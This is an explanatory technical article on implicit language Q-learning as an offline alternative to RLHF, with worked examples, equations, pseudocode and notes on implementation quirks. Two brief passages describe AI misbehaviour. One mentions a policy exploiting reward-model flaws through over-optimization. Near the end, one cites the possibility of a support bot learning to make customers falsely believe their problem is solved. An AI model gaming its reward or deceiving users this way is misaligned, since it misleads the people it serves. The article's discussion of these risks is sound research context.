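# Implicit language Q-learning as an alternative to RLHF for aligning language models with preferences

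## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the offline alternative

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) is a method for steering a language model toward text that scores well on a chosen measure, such as human approval, while training only on existing text. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) adapted it from implicit Q-learning (IQL), a general algorithm. ILQL trains a network to predict how much reward each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) will lead to. When the model generates text, ILQL uses these predictions to make tokens with higher predicted reward more likely.

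The usual way to align a language model with human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human judges compare responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains on new responses that it writes itself. The second model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers first used human comparisons this way on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the wide range of requests that people sent to OpenAI's GPT-3. Human judges preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

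ChatGPT then made RLHF famous. RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still ranks it as the dominant approach to alignment.

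### Text as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of choices, where the reward may come long after the choice that led to it. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe the standard way to apply it to text. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token deterministically produces the next state. The episode ends when the model generates a special end-of-response token. The whole response then receives a single number as its reward, and every earlier token receives zero. The policy gives the probability of each next token in each context, so the language model is itself the policy. Vocabularies often exceed 50,000 tokens, so the model has many actions to choose from.

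In conversation, part of what matters, such as what the other person wants, never appears in the text, so Snell and colleagues treat the token history as a partial observation of the situation. Their vocabulary also includes an end-of-turn token, after which the other speaker may reply and the episode continues.

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers the question "Can I return these shoes?" in three tokens: two words and the end token. Its past answers come in three kinds.

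| First token | Second token | Share of past answers | Reward at the end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | gladly | 10% | 1 |
| Yes | whatever | 40% | 0 |
| No | sorry | 50% | 0.4 |

The return is the sum of rewards from some point onward. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 can shrink rewards that arrive later. The reward for "Yes gladly" comes two steps after the first token, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return at that token is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. RLHF for language models usually sets $\gamma = 1$ because the goal is to optimize the finished response. The calculations below also use $\gamma = 1$.

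The V-value of a context is the return to expect from there under a given policy. Let the policy be the one that reproduces the table. Half the time it opens with "Yes", and then it averages $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$. The other half it opens with "No" and gets 0.4. The V-value of the bare prompt is therefore 0.3. A Q-value is the expected return after one particular token in that context: 0.2 for "Yes", 0.4 for "No". The advantage is the difference,

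$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

or how much better a token is than the context's own value. Here it comes to $-0.1$ for "Yes" and $+0.1$ for "No".

These numbers belong to one policy. "Yes" looks bad only because this policy usually follows it with "whatever". To find out what a token could be worth if every later choice were the best available, one needs the Bellman optimality equation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out in its general form. For text, where the next context $s'$ is certain once the token is chosen, it reduces to

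$$Q^{\star}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{\star}(s',a').$$

The best achievable value of a token is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best token that could come next. After "Yes", the best next token is "gladly", so $Q^{\star}$ is 1 for "Yes". It stays at 0.4 for "No", so the ranking of the two openings is reversed.

A learning algorithm can treat the right side of this equation as a target and move the left side toward it. This is called bootstrapping, because the target contains another of the network's own estimates. Repeated updates propagate a reward at the end of a response back to the early tokens that made it possible, but they can also propagate errors in the estimates.

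### From preference pairs to a reward

The rewards in the table came from nowhere. RLHF derives them from comparisons: a judge sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks one, which yields a preference pair, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that judges pick the stronger one more often, though not always:

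$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. A reward model is a network that learns scores $r$ to fit the recorded choices, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. If the network puts the chosen response one point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if it puts it one point behind, the loss is 1.31. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. Advantages come through such a shift unharmed when $\gamma = 1$, because Q and V move together.

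The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number at the last token of the response. To collect comparisons quickly, Ouyang and colleagues asked judges to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfit in a single pass because the same responses kept reappearing. They therefore trained on all the pairs from a prompt together.

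The judges agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the judges whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of unseen judges with 69.6%. That is respectable given how often people disagree, but it means the reward score is only a rough proxy for what people want. Optimizing too hard for the score can keep raising it while the quality it represents stalls or falls. This is called over-optimization, and much of the next stage is designed to prevent it.

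### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF in its classic form begins with supervised fine-tuning: people write good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. They trained the reward model on comparisons from 33,000 prompts, and then optimized the language model on 31,000 more that carried no human labels at all. The optimizer was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which runs in a loop:

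1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Let the current policy write a response to each one, token by token.
3. Score the finished responses with the reward model.
4. Compute how likely a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, would have been to write the same tokens, and subtract a penalty for the gap.
5. Estimate the advantage of every token with the help of a value network, which predicts the V-value at each position.
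6. Adjust the policy so that tokens with positive advantage become likelier and the others less likely, then return to step 1 with the changed policy.

Step 2 is where new text comes into being, and it makes the method online. No human needs to be present. "Online" here means that the policy keeps producing fresh responses and getting scores for them, and the scores come from a reward model that learned from a fixed batch of comparisons. (One can also go back and collect comparisons on the improved policy, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models.)

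The penalty in step 4 changes the goal from raw reward to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. Most papers write the coefficient as $\beta$, a letter that ILQL uses for something else. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization. Without it, Srivastava and Aggarwal explain, a policy can drift into gibberish that happens to exploit flaws in the reward model. In most PPO implementations the penalty falls on each token separately, so the claim that only the last token earns anything holds for the judges' reward and not for the full training signal.

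PPO's own contribution lies in step 6. It takes several gradient steps on each batch of text, so the policy soon differs from the one that wrote the batch. For each token, let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token had a 10% probability and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 12% does not increase the objective further. If its advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering its probability below 8%. The clipping keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much.

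This loop treats a response both as a whole and as a sequence of tokens. Ouyang and colleagues describe their setup as one prompt, one response and one reward, with no sequence of states. The PPO pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) also samples and scores whole responses, but then computes advantages token by token.

This procedure keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. The policy and the value network must also be trained. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) reduce the memory needed in *trlX*, a software library that supports both PPO and ILQL, by letting the policy, value and reference networks share frozen layers. They report that the most computationally demanding part of PPO is the generation in step 2. This is because a model must write a response one token at a time, whereas it can compute the probabilities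 of every token in an existing response in a single parallel pass, as Han and Hu point out.

PPO uses a value network to estimate advantages token by token. This requires learning a value for every partial response, which Han and Hu call difficult. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular successor to PPO, drops the value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. Lambert attributes the change to saved memory and the lack of any established practice for training value functions on top of language models. ILQL instead relies on learned values more heavily than PPO does.

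### Learning without generating new text

Offline training removes step 2. Under Levine and colleagues' strict definition, the dataset is collected once and never changes, and the policy does not interact with the task until training is over. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train on stored past experience but are not offline in this sense, because they keep adding new experience from each version of the policy.

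The behavior policy is the process that produced the data, which may be people, older models or a mixture. A behavior model is a model trained by ordinary supervised learning to imitate that data, and the symbol $\pi_\beta$ commonly denotes either one. Besides the text, an offline method needs a reward for each example, which can come from a human label, a rule, a reward model or directly from preference pairs. In their summarization experiments, Havrilla and colleagues labeled the two sides of each comparison $+1$ and $-1$ and used those labels as rewards to train ILQL.

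Offline training is attractive because scored text is plentiful and training on it needs only the fast parallel pass. The risk comes from the maximum in the Bellman equation, which ranges over every possible next token, including those that never appear in the data.

In the shoe example, no past answer contains "No refund", so the Q-network has no training data on the value of "refund" after "No". It still outputs a number. If that number is 1.7, which is impossibly high because no reward exceeds 1, the maximum selects it, the target for the opening token "No" becomes 1.7, and "No" now scores higher than "Yes". An error in the other direction, to $-1.7$, would have done no harm because the maximum would not have selected it. So even if the network's errors are as often low as high, maximization selects the high ones, and bootstrapping passes them back to earlier tokens. An online learner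 would soon write "No refund", receive a poor score and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try the answer and get that feedback.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error and tested its effects on a simulated hopping robot, using a standard algorithm of the time. In one experiment, two copies of the algorithm learned from the same stream of data, but only one controlled the robot that produced it. The other copy did markedly worse in every trial. In another experiment, the algorithm failed to learn the task even when given a million steps of expert behavior. It drifted to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

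Robot control differs from text generation, and the paper names continuous, multidimensional actions as a contributing factor. But text has a similar problem, which looks worse in one respect. A context of more than a few tokens usually occurs only once in a dataset, followed by one token, so the data directly supports one Q-value out of 50,000 or more and the network has to extrapolate the rest. A pretrained model helps because it already assigns higher probability to plausible continuations. This protection is incomplete, since Snell and colleagues observed that a behavior model gives small but nonzero probability to extremely unlikely tokens, whose Q-values may be wrong.

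The remedies mostly amount to keeping the learner near its data. Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the policy to actions resembling those in the dataset. In the Bellman equation, the same idea narrows the maximum to tokens that the behavior policy might actually produce:

$$Q^{\star}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' :\, \pi_\beta(a' \mid s') > 0} Q^{\star}(s',a').$$

With this restriction, "sorry" is the only candidate after "No", so the value returns to 0.4. IQL, the method ILQL builds on, approximates this restricted maximum without evaluating unseen actions, which is the central idea of *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021).

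Researchers disagree about how a language model should learn from preferences and favor three approaches. The first, which includes ILQL, learns values from a fixed dataset and tries to limit the problems that arise outside that data. The second is online policy optimization, especially PPO, whose supporters argue that a model needs scores for its current outputs. The third, which includes direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or value network.

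## How implicit language Q-learning works

IQL approximates the restricted maximum in the Bellman equation by training a network to predict V with a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The prediction therefore settles near the top of the Q-values in the data instead of at their average. ILQL keeps this part of IQL almost unchanged and redesigns the rest for text.

### Expectiles

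Suppose a network has to output a single number $m$ for a context in which the data contains three equally common tokens, with Q-values 0, 0 and 10. Ordinary squared error is lowest at the mean, 3.33. An expectile also minimizes squared error, but with different weights for values above and below $m$. For a difference $u = x - m$, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* gives the loss as

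$$L_2^{\tau}(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Values above $m$ get the weight $\tau$ and values below it get $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.9$, an estimate that is too low therefore costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

The loss reaches its minimum where the weighted distances on the two sides balance. For the three values above, that condition is

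$$\tau\,(10 - m) = (1-\tau)\cdot 2m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{10\,\tau}{2-\tau}.$$

| $\tau$ | Expectile of 0, 0 and 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.33 |
| 0.7 | 5.38 |
| 0.9 | 8.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.80 |

The expectile is the mean at $\tau = 0.5$ and approaches the maximum as $\tau$ approaches 1. It rises more slowly when high values are rare. If one value in a hundred is 10 and the rest are 0, the expectile is only 0.83 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 5 at $\tau = 0.99$. An excellent reply that only one writer in a hundred gave will therefore barely raise V at ordinary settings of $\tau$.

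The IQL researchers chose expectiles over quantiles, which would also have worked in principle, because expectiles require only a small change to the usual squared-error loss. They also found that expectiles performed somewhat better.

### Learning values without unseen actions

IQL alternates between two losses, one for each value function:

$$L_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L_2^{\tau}\big(Q_{\hat\theta}(s,a) - V_\psi(s)\big)\Big]$$

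$$L_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r(s,a) + \gamma V_\psi(s') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\psi$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the two networks, and $\hat\theta$ are the parameters of a slowly changing copy of the Q-network. For each state, the first loss moves V toward an upper expectile of the Q-values of the actions that appear in that state in the dataset. The second loss moves each Q-value toward the immediate reward plus the discounted V of the next state.

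These two losses use Q-values only for states and actions that occur together in the dataset. V takes no action as input, so computing the target for Q doesn't require a maximum over 50,000 tokens. In the shoe example, the network may still output 1.7 for "refund" after "No", but neither loss uses that number.

The same example shows how the reward travels. With $\gamma = 1$, the second tokens' Q-values are simply their rewards: 1 for "gladly", 0 for "whatever" and 0.4 for "sorry". After "Yes", the data continues with "gladly" 20% of the time. The mean there is 0.2, but the expectile at $\tau = 0.9$ is

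$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.69.$$

This becomes the Q-value of the opening token "Yes", while "No" gets 0.4. IQL ranks the openings correctly, even though "Yes" did worse on average in the data. At $\tau = 0.7$ it would rank them incorrectly, because "Yes" would get only 0.37. The order changes at about $\tau = 0.73$. If the values were stored in a table, each round of updates would carry the reward back by one token, so a long response would need many rounds before the values of its first tokens reflected the reward at the end.

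The separate value function V keeps the method from confusing good choices with good luck. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* first considers applying the lopsided loss directly to the Q-function, with $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ as the target, but rejects that version because it confuses the two. Suppose a chatbot asks "Refund or exchange?", and one customer in ten replies happily (reward 1) while the others leave (reward 0). The question is worth 0.1, but an expectile over the outcomes at $\tau = 0.9$ would put it at 0.5, as though the chatbot could choose how the customer reacts. With a separate V, the ordinary squared error in $L_Q$ averages over what the customer does, and only the chatbot's own choices enter the expectile. This matters less within a single response, because the next context is certain once the token is chosen. It matters at the boundaries between turns,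 and wherever the same text can receive different rewards.

When IQL's two losses are solved exactly, V provably never falls as $\tau$ rises and never exceeds the best value achievable with actions in the data. V converges to that best value as $\tau \to 1$, and at $\tau = 0.5$ it is the value of the behavior that produced the data. A network trained on finite data only approximates these exact solutions. A larger $\tau$ also makes the optimization harder, so $\tau$ is tuned in practice.

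Two additions make training more stable. One is the copy with parameters $\hat\theta$, called the target network. After each step it moves a small fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the current network:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\hat\theta + \eta\,\theta.$$

Without this delay, V and Q would each train toward a target that shifts whenever the other changes. IQL also trains two Q-functions and uses the smaller estimate when it updates V. An upper expectile favors high estimates, including those that are high by mistake, and using the smaller one means that V trains toward an overestimate only if both Q-functions are too high. For example, if the true value is 0.4 and the two estimates are 0.7 and 0.35, V trains toward 0.35.

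The result so far is a set of values with no policy. IQL obtains one in a separate stage by training a third network, the actor, to imitate the dataset with unequal weights. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q_{\hat\theta}(s,a) - V_\psi(s))\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\Big].$$

At $\beta = 0$, all weights are 1 and this is ordinary imitation. A higher $\beta$ gives more weight to actions with a positive advantage. At $\beta = 5$, an advantage of 1 already gives a weight of 148, and the IQL researchers capped weights at 100 in their experiments. Like the value losses, this stage evaluates only actions from the data. The actor doesn't influence the values, so one can train it after them or alongside them.

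### Steering the behavior model

For text, the state is the token history $h$, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes the values from it. ILQL's Q-network takes only the history as input and returns one number for every token in the vocabulary, whereas a Q-network in robot control usually also takes an action as input and returns a single number.

Implicit language Q-learning treats each token as an action, so the model can adjust the probability of every option exactly. Snell and colleagues' official code, *Implicit Language Q Learning*, also includes a version for comparison that treats a whole utterance as a single action. Such a system has to generate some candidate utterances and score them, because it is impossible to list them all.

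ILQL makes this adjustment while it generates text, and it trains no actor. It needs only the behavior model $\pi_\beta$ and the learned values:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid h)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))\big).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the values are divided by their sum over the vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. The $\beta$ that multiplies the advantage is the steering strength and is unrelated to the subscript in $\pi_\beta$, which is only a label. In practice, the program adds $\beta$ times each token's advantage to the behavior model's log-probability for that token, then normalizes.

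If two tokens have behavior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and advantages of $-1$ and $+1$, their weights at $\beta = 1$ are $0.9\,e^{-1} = 0.331$ and $0.1\,e^{1} = 0.272$. After normalization, the second token's probability rises from 10% to 45%.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the first token | Probability of the second token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
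| 4 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

An actor trained with IQL's weighted imitation would assign the same probabilities as this rule if it fitted its objective perfectly. In practice, ILQL can use a new steering strength for every reply, whereas the actor's is fixed during training.

V has no effect on the sampling probabilities because it is the same for every token in a given context, so the factor $\exp(-\beta V(h))$ cancels in the normalization. Its role is to supply training targets for Q. It also makes the values easier to inspect. For example, the official code has a script that finds the questions with the largest and smallest advantages in a dialogue task.

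In the shoe example, assuming perfect estimates at $\tau = 0.9$, steering with $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of opening with "Yes" from 50% to 57% and the average reward from 0.30 to 0.40. Steering with $\beta = 10$ raises them to 95% and 0.97. The effect at $\beta = 1$ is small because the two openings differ by only 0.29 in value. The effect of a given $\beta$ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards double, the exact Q-values also double, and $\beta$ has twice the effect.

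### The conservatism term

The sampling rule multiplies every token's probability by a factor that depends on its Q-value, including tokens whose Q-values IQL never uses during training. Dropping the actor therefore brings extrapolation error back at generation time. Suppose the behavior model gives an absurd token a probability of one in a million, and the Q-network wrongly estimates its advantage at 4. At $\beta = 1$, the token's weight grows 55-fold and remains negligible. At $\beta = 4$, it grows by a factor of nearly nine million. If the other tokens have advantages near zero, the absurd token then takes about 90% of the probability.

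To prevent this, ILQL adds a term from conservative Q-learning (CQL), another offline algorithm, which lowers the values of actions that the data does not contain. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), who compared implementations of several such algorithms in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give its general form. For a single token $a$ from the data it becomes

$$L_{\text{CQL}} = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(h,a') - Q(h,a).$$

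This is the standard cross-entropy loss for language models, with Q-values in place of the usual output scores. It includes a sum over all possible actions. In robot control there are infinitely many, so Kang and colleagues approximate the sum with 10 to 50 samples from each of three distributions. A text model can compute it exactly because the Q-network already outputs a value for every token.

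Minimizing this term raises the Q-value of the token in the data and lowers each of the others in proportion to its $\exp Q$, so the largest overestimates fall fastest. In an example with only two tokens after "No", the data contains "sorry", with a Q-value of 0.4, but not "refund", with a Q-value of 1.7. Their shares of $\sum \exp Q$ are 21% and 79%, and the loss is 1.54. Gradient descent lowers the Q-value of "refund" and raises that of "sorry", with a gradient of magnitude 0.79 for each. The gradient nearly vanishes once the Q-value of "refund" is well below that of "sorry".

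The full loss for the value model sums three parts over all the tokens that the model is responsible for:

$$L = \sum_t \Big[\underbrace{\big(r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - Q(h_t,a_t)\big)^2}_{\text{fit Q}} + \underbrace{L_2^{\tau}\big(\hat Q(h_t,a_t) - V(h_t)\big)}_{\text{fit V}} + \alpha\, \underbrace{L_{\text{CQL}}(h_t,a_t)}_{\text{conservatism}}\Big],$$

where $\hat Q$ comes from the target network and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the conservatism. The added term also distorts the values of tokens that do occur in the data. Let $y(a)$ be the target for such a token, held fixed, and let $p(a)$ be its share of $\sum \exp Q$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

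$$Q(h,a) = y(a) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p(a)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid h)}\right).$$

The upward error is at most $\alpha/2$, or 0.05 when $\alpha = 0.1$. The downward error has no limit and falls mainly on rare tokens. With the same $\alpha$, a token that makes up 1% of the data's continuations but 5% of $\sum \exp Q$ ends up 0.2 below its target.

The squared error does nothing to hold up the Q-value of a token that never occurs in the data. In a table, that value would fall indefinitely. In a network, the effect is less extreme because contexts share parameters, but the gaps can still become large. Suppose there are 49,999 other tokens with equal Q-values. For the token in the data to account for 90% of $\sum \exp Q$, its Q-value must be 13 points higher than theirs, even on a task whose rewards span a single point. Steering with $\beta = 1$ would then make each of the other tokens hundreds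 of thousands of times less likely relative to that token. This keeps ILQL close to familiar text, but it also suppresses good continuations that no writer in the dataset used.

### The networks

Snell and colleagues use separate transformers for language and for values. The value model replaces the usual next-token output with three small output networks, called heads. Two heads each predict a Q value for every token in the vocabulary, and the third predicts V, a single number. All three use the same internal representation, so one pass through the transformer computes every value at every position. The target network is a slowly updated copy of the value model.

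None of the three losses contains $\pi_\beta$, so a behavior model that is already trained can stay out of memory while the value model learns. Generating each token requires both the behavior model and the Q-predictions, so a standard ILQL system runs two transformers where an actor would need one. The V head can be discarded at generation.

*Implicit Language Q Learning* recommends training each model separately. One first trains the behavior model by imitation, converts its weights into a compatible format and loads them into the ILQL model. Then one trains the values with the imitation loss switched off. To train both together, one can switch the imitation loss back on with a single setting, `awac_weight`.

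### What τ, α and β control

The expectile parameter $\tau$ sets how optimistic the values are about later choices. Setting it to 0.5 treats those choices as only as good as the data's average, while setting it close to 1 puts nearly all the weight on the highest Q-values. At $\tau = 0.99$, an example above the current estimate counts 99 times as much as one below it, so a few lucky labels or overestimated tokens can determine V. The IQL researchers used 0.9 for maze tasks and 0.7 for simulated walking robots. Kang and colleagues found that an overly high $\tau$ reduced IQL's total score on the walking robots by 16.2%.

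Setting the conservatism weight $\alpha$ to zero leaves the values of unseen tokens to chance. A very large $\alpha$ does subtler damage, because the conservatism term then outweighs the rewards. On its own, that term is lowest when $\exp Q$ is proportional to the behavior model's probabilities, and substituting this into the sampling rule gives

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid h)^{1+\beta}.$$

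The Q-heads have become a second behavior model, so steering with them only makes common tokens more common. At $\beta = 1$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012, regardless of the rewards. Text from such a model may look fluent and even score slightly better than ordinary samples, so it is worth checking whether the Q-values still respond to the reward.

The steering strength $\beta$ controls how far generation departs from imitation. At zero, the learned values have no effect. As $\beta$ grows, the behavior model has less influence, until the output always follows the largest Q-value, even when that value is wrong, and loses variety. Because $\beta$ acts only at generation, one can try several settings after training once, whereas changing $\tau$ or $\alpha$ requires retraining the value model.

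Reward scale interacts with the last two settings. Larger rewards strengthen the steering, as the shoe example showed, and weaken the conservatism term relative to the squared errors, which grow with the square of the scale. Normalizing rewards makes settings easier to reuse across tasks. In Kang and colleagues' tests, IQL lost 17.2% of its score without normalization, while a standard CQL implementation did better without it. These were robot tasks, so the results are weak evidence about text, but they show that choices outside the equations can affect scores substantially.

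AgileRL's *Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL)*, the documentation of another public implementation, lists a default discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. At that value, a reward 100 tokens away shrinks to 37% of its size, and one 500 tokens away shrinks to less than 1%.

### One training step and one decoding step

In the pseudocode below, a position counts only if the model is meant to write the next token there. In a dialogue, the other speaker's words are part of the history but are not actions. The next context after the model's end-of-turn token is therefore the one at the start of its next turn, which includes the other speaker's reply.

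```
TRAINING STEP
Input: a batch of texts, with a reward r[t] for each token
       (usually zero except at the end)

run the value model   -> Q1[t], Q2[t] (one number per vocabulary token), V[t]
run the target copy   -> T1[t], T2[t]

for each position t, where the data contains token a:
    next   = V[t+1], or 0 if the text has ended      # no gradient
    y      = r[t] + gamma * next
    loss_Q += (Q1[t][a] - y)^2 + (Q2[t][a] - y)^2

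    q      = min(T1[t][a], T2[t][a])                # no gradient
    u      = q - V[t]
    loss_V += tau * u^2        if u >= 0
              (1 - tau) * u^2  if u < 0

    loss_C += cross_entropy(Q1[t], a) + cross_entropy(Q2[t], a)

take a gradient step on  loss_Q + loss_V + alpha * loss_C
target copy = (1 - eta) * target copy + eta * value model
```

```
DECODING STEP
Input: the history h

run the behavior model on h  -> log-probability L[a] for every token a
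run the value model on h     -> Q[a] = min(Q1[a], Q2[a])

score[a] = L[a] + beta * Q[a]       # subtracting V would change nothing
draw a token from softmax(score) and append it to h
```

The "no gradient" notes matter because the target $y$ depends on V. Without them, the optimizer could also reduce the Q-loss by moving the target toward the prediction.

The trlX version differs from the paper's design in ways that could change an experiment's results. It uses a single transformer, with the value heads attached beside the normal language-model output, and copies only the Q-heads for the target network. This saves memory and allows decoding with one pass per token, but the value losses can also alter the representations the language model depends on.

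trlX trains the language-model output with IQL's advantage-weighted imitation and then steers it again at generation. Two parameters, both named `beta`, set the steering strengths, one in the training configuration and the other in the generation function. If the language model fits its weighted objective perfectly, the two values add up, so setting both to 1 would correspond to $\beta = 2$ in the paper's rule. Setting the training value to zero makes every weight 1 and restores an ordinary behavior model. AgileRL defaults to zero and offers an optional cap on the weights, which trlX lacks.

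When decoding, trlX uses the smaller of the two target Q-values and, by default, keeps only the 20 highest-scoring tokens. It makes this cut after steering, so a token that a mistaken Q-value has pushed into the top 20 is kept. It then divides the combined score by the temperature, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the effect of the advantages as well as sharpening the language model's distribution.

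The official code and the trlX trainer also assign rewards differently. The official code gives a reward after each turn of a dialogue and sets the additional per-token reward to zero in all experiments. The trlX trainer accepts one reward per text, rescales the rewards across the dataset to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and places each on the last token that the model is meant to write. The trainer's variable `dones` is 1 while a text continues and 0 when it ends, the reverse of what the name suggests.

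The name `alpha` can also cause confusion. In the paper it is the weight of the conservatism term, which trlX calls `cql_scale`, but in trlX and AgileRL it is the rate at which the target network follows the current one, written $\eta$ above. AgileRL's default is 0.005, so the contribution of the target's old weights halves after about 138 updates. The model constructor in trlX defaults to 0.99, which makes the target almost a copy of the current network at every update.

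The configuration for *trlx LORA support*, a logged experiment with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, sets $\tau$ to 0.7, `cql_scale` to 0.1 and `alpha` to 0.001, with a target update every five steps and a limit of 1,000 steps. Under the update rule in the published code, the target heads after 1,000 steps would be a weighted average with 82% of the weight still on their random starting values. V trains only toward those heads, so very little of the reward signal would have reached it.

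## The case for learning values from existing data

The case for ILQL starts with a limitation of ordinary language models, which learn to imitate what people are likely to type next but are not rewarded for succeeding at a task. In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, an essay written soon after the release of ChatGPT, Levine proposed treating such a model as a model of human behavior and using reinforcement learning to add a goal. Levine, who co-wrote both the IQL and ILQL papers, considered RLHF a step in the right direction but a narrow one, because it aims at answers that people like. Levine also noted that ChatGPT almost never asked a clarifying question. A tutoring system rewarded for its student's exam result would have a reason to ask, since a question that brings no immediate reward can lead to a better result many turns later.

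Snell and colleagues list five conditions that a practical method should meet, and grade the alternatives against them:

| Condition | Filtered fine-tuning | Online RL | ILQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | yes | no | yes |
| Optimizes any reward the user specifies | partly | yes | yes |
| Practical in interactive settings | yes | no | yes |
| Uses existing data | yes | no | yes |
| Combines parts of different examples | no | yes | yes |

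ILQL's inventors chose the conditions for comparing methods and also rated the methods against them, and some of the ratings are debatable. Calling ILQL "easy to use" is questionable because it uses three transformers and took about twice as long to train as supervised methods in their own experiments. They also rate online RL as unable to use existing data, though RLHF's reward model is trained on stored comparisons. The freedom to choose any reward also carries risks. Levine points out that a support bot might learn to make customers believe it has solved their problem, and that sales or disinformation bots could optimize directly for people's reactions.

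The original paper contains no comparison with PPO. Every rival that ILQL faced there also learned from fixed data: ordinary and filtered fine-tuning, a one-step value method and several other offline algorithms. Its claims against online RL are therefore arguments about cost and practicality, and they leave open which approach produces better text. (Havrilla and colleagues ran ILQL against PPO a year later.)

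### The cost of practice

Online methods learn by trial and error, and in a dialogue task each trial is a conversation with a real or simulated person. Snell and colleagues argue that real people are too slow and expensive for algorithms that need so many trials, and that building a realistic simulated person may be close to impossible once the conversation is rich enough. Offline methods can instead learn from logs of past conversations, which already contain real reactions. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) also argues that offline RL can optimize a score for a whole response, as online RL does, in about the training time of ordinary supervised learning.

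This argument matters when the reward depends on what the other person does next. It is weak against RLHF for single responses, which needs no conversation partner.

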